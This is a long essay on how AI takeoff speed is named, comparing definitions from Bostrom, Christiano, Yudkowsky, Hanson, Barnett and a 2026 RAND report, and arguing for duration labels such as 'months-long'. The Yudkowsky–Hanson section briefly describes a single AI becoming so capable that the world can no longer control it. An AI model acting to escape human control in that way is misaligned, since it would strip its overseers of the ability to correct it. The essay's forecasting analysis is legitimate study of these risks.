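# Naming the speed of AI takeoff by days, months, years or decades, and what the names lead people to expect

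## What AI takeoff is, and three things its "speed" can mean

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. Researchers, AI companies and forecasters disagree about whether it will happen, and those who expect it disagree about how fast it will be. They mostly call it slow or fast, but different authors mean different things by those words. One proposal is to name the unit of time instead, and speak of a days-long, months-long, years-long or decades-long takeoff. Whether that helps depends on what a word for takeoff speed should describe, and there are at least three candidates.

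The usual starting point of takeoff is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do about all the cognitive work that people can do. Tom Davidson, who built a well-known model of takeoff, sets the bar in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* at AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. He says this could be many systems working together. OpenAI's strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, defines AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

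The far end is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) reserved the word for a general intelligence that far outperforms even the most gifted people in every cognitive domain of any importance. A chess program that beats all human players doesn't qualify, because it surpasses people in only one domain.

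### AI that builds better AI

The main reason to expect a takeoff is that building AI is itself intellectual work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

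Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out the repetition that Good's argument needs but that Good left unstated. A first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at AI research, among other things. The improvement can come in many ways, such as an AI system designing better chips, making its successor cheaper to train, adjusting its own weights (the numbers that training sets), or rewriting its harness (the software around a model that lets it use tools and do tasks). Small pieces of this already exist. Ord's examples include AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, AI that helps write code for new AI systems, and AI that runs experiments to improve them.

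None of this guarantees an explosion. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the whole family of cases, including those in which people still do almost all of the work and those in which the gains soon fizzle out. What happens depends on how strong the loop is, and Bostrom's 2014 book offers a simple way to think about that. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, gives his equation:

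rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first people supply the effort. At some point, which Bostrom calls crossover, the system begins to supply most of it, and from then on optimization power grows with the system's ability.

The reading-group post illustrates how far an ordinary useful tool is from crossover. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster. Google's own staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the internet, or 0.5% of their working hours. The company therefore saves about 0.05% of its working time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback loop too small for anyone to notice. If Google's employees instead used its services for nearly everything they did,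 a 10% improvement across all those services would make them close to 10% more productive, and the next round of improvements would come noticeably sooner.

Recalcitrance, the bottom of the fraction, is harder to judge. Bostrom thought it would probably fall around human level, which together with rising effort would make takeoff quick. The reading-group post sets out his argument in ten steps and finds it unconvincing. Kevin Kelly, a critic cited in the post, objects that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much because slower processes will soon limit it. The disagreement continues today, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a "persistent bottleneck" position, which holds that fundamental constraints limit the pace whatever role AI plays in research. The loop is therefore a contested reason to expect acceleration,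 and it is not enough by itself to estimate how many months or years takeoff would take.

### Sooner is different from faster

In two invented forecasts, Anna expects takeoff to start in January 2028 and last five years, while Ben expects it to start in January 2040 and last three months.

Ben expects a takeoff twenty times as fast as Anna's, but his starts twelve years later and ends in April 2040, more than seven years after hers. So Anna expects superintelligence sooner, even though she expects a slower takeoff.

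Anna and Ben disagree about two quantities. The *timeline* is the time from today until a stated milestone, here the start of takeoff. The *duration* is the calendar time from the start of takeoff to its end. People measure both in years, and in conversation "AI is going to be fast" could refer to either.

Real forecasters hold views of both kinds. Bostrom's view in a 2009 essay is close to Ben's. He thought that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that nobody could know which, but that the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker. In one type of scenario, he thought it could take weeks or hours. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay in the AI risk newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suggests that many people who do not worry much about AI catastrophe now expect AGI within a few years, but a very long wait before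 AI transforms the real world. Their view is closer to Anna's, though with a longer stretch at the end.

Bostrom had kept the two questions apart since *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which asked when superhuman AI would come and, separately, how fast it would follow once AI had reached the human level. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, he complained that some reviewers of his book seemed to think he had a strong opinion about how long human-level machines would take to develop, which he did not. He did expect superintelligence to come shortly after such machines, and perhaps the reviewers mistook his firm view about that interval for one about when human-level machines would arrive.

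People preparing for takeoff need the timeline to decide when preparations must be finished, and the duration to judge how much they can leave to work out along the way. If a government starts work in October 2026 and Anna is right, it has a little over a year before takeoff begins. It will have very little ready by then, but it will have five years to watch what the systems do, pass laws, and amend the ones that turn out to be bad. If Ben is right, the government has about thirteen years before takeoff begins, and takeoff then lasts one season. Anything that takes longer than a season to set up has to exist by the end of 2039, and its designers will have to work without having seen the systems it is for.

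Timelines and takeoff speed may be correlated, but forecasters disagree about the direction. *Planning for AGI and beyond* puts them in a two-by-two matrix, with short or long timelines on one axis and slow or fast takeoff on the other. It reports that many at OpenAI think short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination, partly because they expect shorter timelines to make a slower takeoff more likely. Planned Obsolescence suggests the opposite correlation, that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait for its first milestone, AI that fully automates scientific work. Either could be right, but stating the disagreement requires separate terms for timelines and takeoff speed.

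### How the gain falls within the duration

Even if everyone accepted Anna's start date and five-year duration, they could still expect very different things of those years, because they could disagree about the *shape* of takeoff, which is how the gain in ability is spread over that time.

A little mathematics makes the differences vivid. Many models of the loop use an equation that Ord discusses at length:

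rate of change of A = k × A^r

Here A is the ability of the AI, k is a constant, and r expresses how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. With r = 0 there is no feedback, and ability rises by the same amount every year. With r = 1 the rate of improvement doubles whenever ability doubles, which gives exponential growth. With r above 1, a doubling of ability more than doubles the rate, and in the equation ability becomes infinite at a finite date.

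Suppose ability starts at 1, and k is set in each case so that ability reaches 1,024 after exactly five years. The end value is arbitrary, chosen because it is ten doublings. Ability then grows as follows.

| Years since the start | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 206 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 410 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 615 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 819 | 256 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

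All three paths are "years-long" takeoffs that start in 2028 and last five years. On the exponential path, ability has reached only 32 by the halfway point, about 3% of the eventual gain, and half of the gain comes in the last six months. On the path with r = 2, AI after four years is only five times as able as at the start, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the takeoff had been disappointing. Half of the gain on that path comes in the last two days.

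The r = 2 column shows an exaggerated case. Such curves head toward infinite growth, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in that. He also shows that infinite growth is harder to get than the equation suggests, because each trip round the loop takes some time. Milder versions of the same pattern do appear in serious forecasts. OpenAI wrote that even if the transition starts slowly, it expects things to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". Progress could also come in a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about Davidson's model, describes a world in which a single key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with no gradual progress in between.

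The shape of a takeoff depends on how capability is measured. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what A should stand for, since researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. In the table, the r = 1 path looks badly lopsided when counted in units but perfectly even when counted in doublings, with two a year from beginning to end. Anyone who calls a takeoff smooth or sudden therefore has to say which measure they mean. A duration is less exposed to this problem, because once people agree on the two milestones, they can read the time between them off a calendar. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a takeoff estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that gives a duration without specifying a shape. The estimate is 1.5 years at full speed, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all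 cognitive tasks.

Shape determines how useful the early years are as a warning to the government in Anna's world. If the government plans to bring in strict rules once AI is halfway to superintelligence on the table's scale, it will have two and a half years left on the even path, six months on the exponential one, and a weekend with r = 2. Shape also affects what people can learn on the way. OpenAI prefers a gradual transition because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to regulate. Ord argues that when each new model is a much bigger step up from the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

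### What a name has to get across

A person who hears that takeoff will be "slow" could therefore conclude that it is far off, that it will take a long time, or that it will proceed without sudden jumps. Any one of these might be true while the other two are false, and they call for different preparations.

A name for takeoff speed is useful if speaker and hearer take it to mean the same quantity, but people do understand these names differently. In the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon admits to having long understood "slow takeoff" as a statement about calendar time, when others on the forum meant a smooth takeoff. Raemon worried that policymakers new to the subject would think it meant that AGI was further away. One reader agreed that the term was confusing, but took "fast" to mean the slope of the curve, which was not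 how Raemon had used it in the post's title.

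## How "slow" and "fast" takeoff came to mean different things

Raemon's misreading was easy to make because "slow takeoff" had acquired several technical meanings by 2024, and the argument that produced much of the vocabulary was not mainly about speed.

### One project or many

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, debated takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to become so capable, so quickly, that the rest of the world could no longer control it. His position became known as "hard takeoff", or "Foom". He proposed recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, though he later suggested that a hard takeoff could happen without it.

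Hanson's main objection was that one AI project, or even a handful, was unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else. He thought of AI as an input to the economy, a little like electricity, rather than an invention that arrives on a particular day. Eric Drexler, who expects AI to develop as a large collection of specialised services, later took a related view. He argued that research around the world already improves the tools of research, and that a system that improves only itself is at the far end of a continuum.

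People came to call Hanson's side "soft" and sometimes "slow". "Slow" fits badly because Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months. At its recent growth rate of roughly 3% a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. If it doubled every three months, it would be sixteen times as large after one year.

The original contrast was about where the gains happen. Yudkowsky and Hanson could have agreed exactly on how long takeoff would last and still disagreed about whether it would be hard or soft. But Yudkowsky also expected his single AI to improve very fast, and "hard" sounds sudden, so it was natural for later readers to treat his claims about where and how fast the gains would happen as one.

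### Bostrom's clock

In his 2014 book, Bostrom dropped most of this vocabulary and classified takeoffs by how long they last. He measured from when a system reaches roughly human level to when it reaches what he calls strong superintelligence, a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

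This scheme classifies takeoffs only by duration. The label doesn't depend on how many projects make the gains or on the shape of the curve. The endpoint is also much more demanding than the one in Bostrom's 2009 essay, where a system qualified if it far outperformed the most gifted individuals. An AI could do that and still fall well short of humanity's combined abilities, in which case takeoff would be over by the earlier standard but not the later one.

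The thresholds leave a gap, since a takeoff of three weeks is too long to be fast and too short to be moderate. The bigger problem in practice is that the moderate category is so wide. In the invented forecasts above, Ben's takeoff lasts three months and Anna's lasts five years, but both count as moderate, so Bostrom's terms don't distinguish their forecasts.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, repeats Bostrom's three speeds and calls them "seemingly in line with common usage", but applies them to a different event. It describes takeoff as something like AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. If a developer kept a vastly superhuman system in a locked laboratory for five years, the system would have completed Bostrom's takeoff but might have barely begun this one. The group warns that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred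 are generally ambiguous. Some critics doubt that clock time is the right measure. They would rather count the work people must do to make the systems safe, although they admit that this is harder to measure.

### Christiano's two doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published the most influential alternative in 2018. In his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%.

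Christiano's definition depends on the word "complete", which is easy to overlook. It means that the four-year doubling must finish before the explosive year begins. Without it, output that stayed flat for three years and doubled in the fourth would meet the definition, even though all the growth came in that one year.

This test concerns the order of two economic events, and AI, human-level ability and superintelligence are not part of it. "Slow" therefore means that the economy passes through an intermediate stage on the way to explosive growth. Growth in that stage would already be about six times today's rate. A third possibility is that output never doubles within a single year. People who expect this expect no takeoff in Christiano's sense, even if they expect superintelligent machines.

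Christiano thought the real disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence. He expected weaker AI to have already changed the world a great deal by then. He guessed that AI capable of producing 50% annual growth would come years, rather than months or decades, before AI capable of producing 100%. He concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, a conclusion that has confused people ever since.

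Some invented numbers show how that can be true. Two worlds both have an output of 100 in January 2030, and both reach superintelligence in January 2040. In the fast world, output grows 3% a year and stands at 134 when superintelligence arrives. In the slow world, output grows 3% a year until 2034, doubles over the next four years, and then doubles in 2038 and again in 2039. By January 2038 it is 225, against 127 in the fast world, and by January 2040 it is 900. The slow world is ahead on every date from 2034 until superintelligence arrives.

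In the chat log Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post passage by passage and objected that it was "disingenuous to phrase it this way". He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects *later* than he does, counting from the present. They get "sooner" only by counting back from the arrival of superintelligence, and that date depends on who is right. Superintelligence is within reach earlier if AI can cross the critical threshold in one leap than if it has to get there step by step.

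In the example, that means moving the fast world's superintelligence forward, say to January 2035. The slow world then leads for one year, by the end of which its output is about 15% higher, before the fast world overtakes it. Yudkowsky describes the correct graph similarly, with the slow line starting to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaching the top later.

I think Yudkowsky is right that "sooner", in ordinary English, means less time from now. His objection doesn't affect Christiano's more important claim that superintelligence will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

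### Why a smooth takeoff can be "fast"

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about that claim. Christiano argues that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a better one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact as a full one. If both are true, powerful AI should show up in world output before incredibly powerful AI exists. He thinks this pattern has held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

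Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they must matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, there was a reactor that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. His favourite biological example is the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will select for it, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that the two cases differ, but not that the AI case will be smooth.

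Another reason he expects world output to stay on trend until very late is that regulation can delay the benefits of AI. Designing a vaccine can already take a day, he says, and the rest of the delay is bureaucracy, so AI that designs it in an hour would hardly change when people get it. If regulators hold back useful AI systems long enough to prevent the four-year doubling, and a later system then gets past all the obstacles at once, the takeoff counts as "fast" under Christiano's definition, even if the delays didn't change how quickly AI improved.

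Even without bureaucracy, economic output is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI may improve gradually for years while its part remains too small to affect total output. By the time the AI-driven part is large enough to affect the total, it will soon dominate the economy.

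The result of Christiano's test is quite sensitive to how fast the AI sector grows. If the AI sector triples every year, however small it starts, and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, total output grows about 2.2-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins. The takeoff then counts as slow. If the AI sector quadruples every year instead, output grows only about 1.7-fold in those four years, and the takeoff counts as fast. In both cases the AI sector follows a smooth exponential curve, with no jumps.

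One response is to separate the technology from its effects. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, which present a model in the style of Davidson's, distinguish "capabilities takeoff speed", how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from "impact takeoff speed", how quickly its effect on the world grows over that period. Bostrom's thresholds belong with the first and Christiano's doublings with the second. Many speakers don't say which they mean. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says only "slow takeoff". It argues about "slow, continuous" takeoff instead because that is probably what he means.

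### A catalogue of definitions

By 2020 Matthew Barnett, who was writing about AI forecasting, had grown tired of asking people what they meant by slow or fast takeoff and getting answers he had not expected. He compiled a catalogue of about a dozen definitions. Besides the ones above, it contains:

- *Continuous takeoff*, Barnett's own preferred notion, in which AI makes no large jump above what an extrapolation of past progress would predict. He took the underlying idea of a discontinuity from the researcher Katja Grace.
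- *Gradual takeoff*, which some readers preferred because a curve can be continuous in the mathematical sense and still be almost vertical.
- Tobias Baumann's version of *soft takeoff*, which turns on how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of world economic activity. Baumann wanted to avoid thresholds such as "human level", since AI will probably pass people in some fields long before others. He also allowed for time other than clock time, such as "political time", which runs faster when society is changing faster.
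- *Semihard takeoff*, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, about which Barnett could say little except that it lies between soft and hard.

The term "continuous takeoff" is also ambiguous, because whether a change in AI progress counts as a discontinuity depends on how much earlier history the forecaster fits the curve to. The same is true of the industrial revolution. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century would have badly underestimated the next one.

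A reviewer of the catalogue reduced most of it to three axes: locality, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated; wall-clock time, which Bostrom used; and the trend of world output. If output continues its exponential growth, there is no takeoff on the output axis, even if somebody builds a superintelligence. If the doubling time shrinks steadily, takeoff is slow, and if the curve breaks, takeoff is hard. A takeoff's position on one axis does not fix its position on the others. For example, someone who expects many competing projects, a takeoff lasting a few weeks and a clean break in the output curve is on the "soft" side of the locality axis and the "hard" side of the output axis.

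### Old definitions in a 2026 report

The definitions have since passed from blogs and forums into policy research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND Corporation report, introduces takeoff to decision-makers using Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions. Language models did the primary drafting, and human researchers directed, reviewed and fact-checked the text, so its account is worth checking against the originals.

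It reports Bostrom's thresholds and Christiano's two doublings accurately, but it adds to Christiano's definition that slow takeoff is "continuous rather than discontinuous". That reasonably describes what Christiano expects, but it isn't part of his definition. If output doubled over four years and then rose a hundredfold in one afternoon, takeoff would be slow by his test but highly discontinuous. The quadrupling AI sector above is the reverse case, a continuous path that counts as fast by his test.

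The report then sorts expert opinion under its own labels. On the "gradual" view, AI goes from human level to substantially superhuman over years. On the "rapid" view, a feedback loop compresses years of progress into months or weeks, which the report says corresponds to "fast" or "moderate" in Bostrom's terms. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts days at most, and his moderate takeoff covers both months and years, so much of the report's central disagreement falls within his moderate category. The report distinguishes the growth of capabilities from their spread through the economy, and it warns that the two could diverge if AI improves quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it.

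| Author | Start | End | What counts as slow | What counts as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Hanson | No exact threshold | No exact threshold | "Soft": many projects share the gains, at any speed | "Hard": one project quickly outstrips the world |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Roughly human-level AI | AI vastly beyond all humanity combined | Decades or centuries | Minutes, hours or days (months or years are "moderate") |
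| AI Impacts | AI has little influence on the world | AI has overwhelming influence | As Bostrom | As Bostrom |
| Christiano, 2018 | None given | First one-year doubling of world output | A complete four-year doubling comes first | No complete four-year doubling comes first |
| Baumann | None given | None given | AI's share of the economy rises gradually | AI's share rises quickly |
| Barnett, "continuous" | None given | None given | AI stays close to the extrapolated trend | AI jumps far above the trend |
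| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Human-level AI | Substantially superhuman AI | "Gradual": years | "Rapid": months or weeks |

The different definitions also affect whether people think takeoff has started, even if they agree on the facts. Some who use Christiano's definition say it has not, because AI has yet to visibly change the growth of world output. Others say it has, because AI systems already beat most people in some fields and speed up work in programming and mathematics. A third group replies that if takeoff has begun while the world still looks so ordinary, it is the kind Christiano would call fast.

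### One takeoff of 18 months

Suppose that an AI system reaches AGI in January 2036 and that superintelligence follows in July 2037. Is this takeoff slow or fast?

Bostrom's scheme gives the most definite answer: a takeoff of eighteen months is moderate, neither slow nor fast. This assumes that the system of July 2037 surpasses humanity as a whole. If it only surpasses every individual person, the takeoff is not yet complete by Bostrom's definition and could still turn out to be slow.

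Whether a takeoff counts as "hard" or "soft" depends on who built the system and how close the competition was. The same 18-month takeoff would be hard if one company's AI left all the others behind, and soft if six companies and two governments reached the same point within weeks of each other.

For Christiano, whether takeoff was slow or fast depends mostly on what happened before 2036. If weaker AI doubled world output from the start of 2032 to the end of 2035, and output doubled again during 2037, takeoff was slow. If output instead grew 3% a year until the end of 2036 and then doubled during 2037, takeoff was fast. If output never doubled within a year, perhaps because factories, power stations and regulators could not keep up, there was no takeoff by his definition, even though a superintelligence now exists.

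The 2026 report's labels are ambiguous here too, because a year and a half could be a short case of "years" or a long case of "months". Whether the takeoff was continuous would depend on how AI progressed between the two dates and on which earlier trend one compared it with.

A forecast of an 18-month takeoff is therefore quite precise, but in most of these schemes it is not enough to classify the takeoff as "slow" or "fast".

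### Whether "slow" sounds like "later"

In September 2024, Raymond Arnold (Raemon) published *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He traces the confusion to Christiano, who popularised the term and happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and longer timelines. As long as the same people held both views, a listener could confuse the two and rarely notice.

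Arnold's main argument is that smooth takeoffs may well be faster than sharp ones. In a smooth takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help develop the next, so the gains start to compound early, whereas in a sharp one AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. He therefore weakly expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average, and thinks it perverse to call them slow. He had already objected to the word "slow" and offered replacements, and was annoyed that people still used it. He blamed it for a great deal of wasted argument on LessWrong.

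Arnold's post also contains a small example of the problem, even though he had thought about the terminology for years. He says he used to read "slow takeoff" as a takeoff that lasts longer, and in the same sentence he equates this with what people now call long timelines, which is a different quantity.

A natural reply is that speed and arrival date are different things, and that English speakers have no trouble telling them apart. People who hear that a flight is fast don't conclude that it leaves tonight, and a slow flight that took off this morning will land before a fast one that departs next week. On this view, "slow takeoff" is a good phrase for a takeoff that goes slowly, and people who think it means a later takeoff have misunderstood it.

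The reply is correct about flights because passengers know the departure time from a timetable, so "fast" can only describe the journey. Nobody has a timetable for AI, so what listeners infer depends on the dates they assume. A listener who vaguely assumes that takeoff is starting about now will infer that a slower one ends later, which is valid given that assumption. Someone with a fixed end date in mind will infer that a slower takeoff must start sooner, which is how Christiano's "larger impact, sooner" works. The reply also works only for the ordinary sense of "slow", taking a long time, but Arnold was complaining about people who use the word to mean smooth.

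## The proposal to name the time unit, and the arguments for and against it

Raymond Arnold wanted people to stop saying "slow" when they meant "smooth". In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, he recommended "smooth" and "sharp", but was also happy with "soft" and "hard", and would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" if they were shorter.

One commenter rejected the whole list because every candidate was a pair of opposites. A choice between two opposites conveys one bit of information, which the commenter thought "far too little to characterize takeoff".

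A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The answer to "Slow or fast?" conveys less than a bit because people draw the line in different places. The commenter pointed out that one person calls a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, while another calls it slow if it lasts more than six months. They will use opposite words for any duration in between, such as Anna's five-year takeoff, which the first would call "fast" and the second "slow".

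Published definitions clash in the same way. In the blog post *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, a fast takeoff means "a few years of ramp up" and then another couple of years while businesses adopt the technology. Planned Obsolescence calls a takeoff "slow" if the world goes from automated science to unrecognisable within a matter of years, and "fast" if that takes months, weeks or days. A takeoff of three or four years is therefore fast by the first definition and slow by the second. The blog post also notes that people disagree about what "slow takeoff" means.

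### Four labels and the rule behind them

The commenter who raised the one-bit objection avoids labels and prefers to name a start and an end, then give a number. Someone replied with a shorter alternative, suggesting that in most cases people could name the unit they expect to measure takeoff in, and say "days-long takeoff", "months-long takeoff", "years-long takeoff" or "decades-long takeoff".

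This proposal is close to Bostrom's 2014 scheme without the adjectives. It also splits his wide "moderate" category in two, so Ben's forecast is now called a months-long takeoff and Anna's a years-long one.

If a listener thinks the four labels are equally likely, hearing one of them conveys two bits of information, twice the most that "slow" or "fast" could convey. Few listeners think all four are equally likely. Someone who gives months and years 45% each, and days and decades 5% each, learns about 1.5 bits on average. Most of that comes from learning whether the speaker means months or years.

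### What a unit does better than an adjective

"Months-long" is an ordinary English adjective for strikes, sieges and droughts, and nobody who reads about a months-long strike takes the phrase as a prediction of when the strike will begin. "Slow" is easier to misread. According to *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, some sceptics would understand "slow takeoff" to mean that true AGI is decades away, which is a claim about timelines rather than speed. They could misread "decades-long takeoff" in the same way, but only by ignoring the word "long", which shows that the phrase describes a duration.

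The unit label protects against misreading only if people keep the "-long" suffix. "Takeoff in months" could mean that takeoff will start within months or that it will take months once it starts, and someone shortening a headline could write the phrase by accident.

A forecast that names a time unit is also easier to check afterwards than one that says "fast". On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, the question *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines "fast" with a number, because nobody could settle a bet on the word alone. Within six months of the first AGI, superintelligence has to arrive and cause significant and disruptive change.

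The Manifold question still mixes duration with date, because its answers are dates. A bettor who is certain of a three-month takeoff in 2035 has to buy "After 2030 / Never". So does one who is certain that takeoff will last forty years, and one who thinks it will never happen. If the question asked how long superintelligence will take after AGI, with days, months, years, decades and never as the answers, these three bettors would each choose a different one.

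Naming the time unit also lets two forecasters see how far apart they are. Suppose two colleagues both expect a "slow" takeoff, but one means eight months and the other means twelve years. They may plan together for some time before discovering the difference, which the labels "months-long" and "years-long" would have made clear immediately. The labels can also reveal agreement. A reader of Planned Obsolescence and a reader of *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined* could argue about whether takeoff will be slow or fast, and then learn that both expect it to be years-long.

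The label's shortness also matters. Arnold doubted that people would stick with "continuous" and "discontinuous" because they have four and five syllables. "Months-long" has two. Another commenter on his post complained that predictions are what matter, but a slogan has room for about five words.

### Is "slow" already a scale?

One commenter in the thread denied that "slow" and "fast" are binary, since people can treat them as a continuum on which one takeoff is slower or faster than another. Used this way, the commenter said, the words are about as good a shorthand as anyone could hope for without explicit quantities.

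"Fast" and "slow" work well for comparisons. "Ben expects a faster takeoff than Anna" is clear without a threshold. They work less well for describing a single forecast, because their meaning depends on a comparison class. "A tall man" is informative because people know roughly how tall men are. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so a listener who hears "a fast takeoff" has to guess what the speaker is comparing it with. It could be Yudkowsky's scenario, the industrial revolution or the last decade of AI progress, and these differ in speed by several orders of magnitude.

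The reply also works only if everyone uses the same scale. If some people rank takeoffs by duration and others by smoothness, even "slower than" is ambiguous. But everyone would agree that a months-long takeoff is shorter than a years-long one.

### Minutes, weeks, and the edges of a unit

Another commenter added "minutes long takeoff" to the four labels, and recalled a paper which estimated that a computer virus could destroy most of the Internet in about fifteen minutes. The comparison is loose, because a virus spreads by copying itself, whereas an AI system in takeoff has to produce something better than itself, and we can infer little about how long that takes from the speed of copying. But Bostrom had also allowed for takeoffs of minutes or hours, so without a label for them the vocabulary would leave out a position that people have taken.

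The proposed rule is to name the time unit, so it also works for units outside the four examples. Someone who expects takeoff to last minutes can call it "minutes-long". "Weeks-long" fills the gap between days and months, and describes the three-week takeoff that fell between Bostrom's categories.

A more serious complaint is that the units are coarse. Takeoffs of two months and eleven months share a label, although one lasts five and a half times as long as the other. Takeoffs of eleven and thirteen months might get different labels, although they differ by less than a fifth. It is also unclear how to label a thirteen-month takeoff, because "years-long" suggests at least two years and "months-long" suggests less than one.

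People could agree on a convention, such as using the largest unit of which there are at least two. Takeoffs of 11 and 13 months would then both be "months-long", as would the 18-month takeoff, whose category was unclear under the 2026 RAND report's labels. But the convention only moves the boundary between months and years, so 23 months and 25 months would now get different labels. Any set of categories has this problem. It does little harm in conversation, where two forecasters who say "months-long" and "years-long" will soon discover that they mean 23 and 25 months, but more if someone counts the labels in a survey and reports that experts are split.

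### Long and short takeoff

Commenters in the thread considered "long" and "short", the obvious words if duration is what matters. One leaned towards "long duration" and "short duration" takeoff, but admitted that the phrases were clumsy. Someone replied that "duration" added syllables without adding much meaning, and that "long takeoff" and "short takeoff" would be about as clear. Another reader found these strange, perhaps because they were so close to "long timelines" and "short timelines". In a further reply, someone wondered whether this resemblance was the real problem, since "takeoff" and "timelines" both begin with T and are of similar length.

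The complaint applies in part to the unit label, which also contains the word "long". A listener who half hears "decades-long takeoff" could easily think the speaker expects AGI decades from now, since decades are a natural length for a timeline. "Days-long takeoff" avoids this problem because no one would call a few days a long timeline.

### Why not just give the number?

Some people would give numbers instead of labels. Tom Davidson did so for his model of takeoff, and Astral Codex Ten describes him as departing from the old terminology in favour of "real time units". Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

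Davidson's summary of the model, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, also uses numbers as labels, such as "<3 year takeoff" and "<10 year takeoff". Counting from the automation of 20% of AI research to the automation of all of it, Davidson gives these probabilities of about 30% and 70%, which leaves about 40% for a takeoff of between three and ten years. The label "years-long" would cover both those takeoffs and one of two years. Numerical labels of this form also have the advantage of being nested. Takeoffs of 35 and 37 months fall on different sides of the three-year line, but both count as "<10 year" takeoffs, so a reader can see that they are close.

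A commenter on Arnold's post went further and suggested three numbers, in the form x/y/z. The commenter's forecast, as of mid-2024, was 1.5/1/0.5 years. A researcher friend's was more like 4/2/0.1, and other acquaintances seemed to expect something like 20/80/never.

The numbers in the first two forecasts get smaller, so they have to be the lengths of successive stretches rather than dates counted from 2024. The first forecaster's three stretches end after three years, in mid-2027, and the friend's end after 6.1 years, in about August 2030. If takeoff consists of the last two stretches, it lasts 1.5 years in the first forecast and 2.1 years in the friend's. Those lengths are close, but the first forecaster expects the final stretch to take half as long as the one before it, and the friend expects it to take a twentieth as long. A unit label would hide most of this difference. The commenter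 called these "different shaped lines" and doubted that words could be precise enough for lines with several slopes.

The notation also allows "never", for people who expect AI to stall halfway. They can't use a unit label, because every unit label implies that takeoff will finish.

The proposer of x/y/z admits that it is "much more cumbersome", and a reader can't interpret "4/2/0.1" without being told which milestones the numbers refer to. Numbers can also suggest more confidence than the forecaster has. The 0.1 works out to 36.5 days, but the forecaster presumably didn't mean to be that exact. Someone who has no idea whether takeoff will last three months or eight can honestly say "months-long", but any single figure would sound falsely precise.

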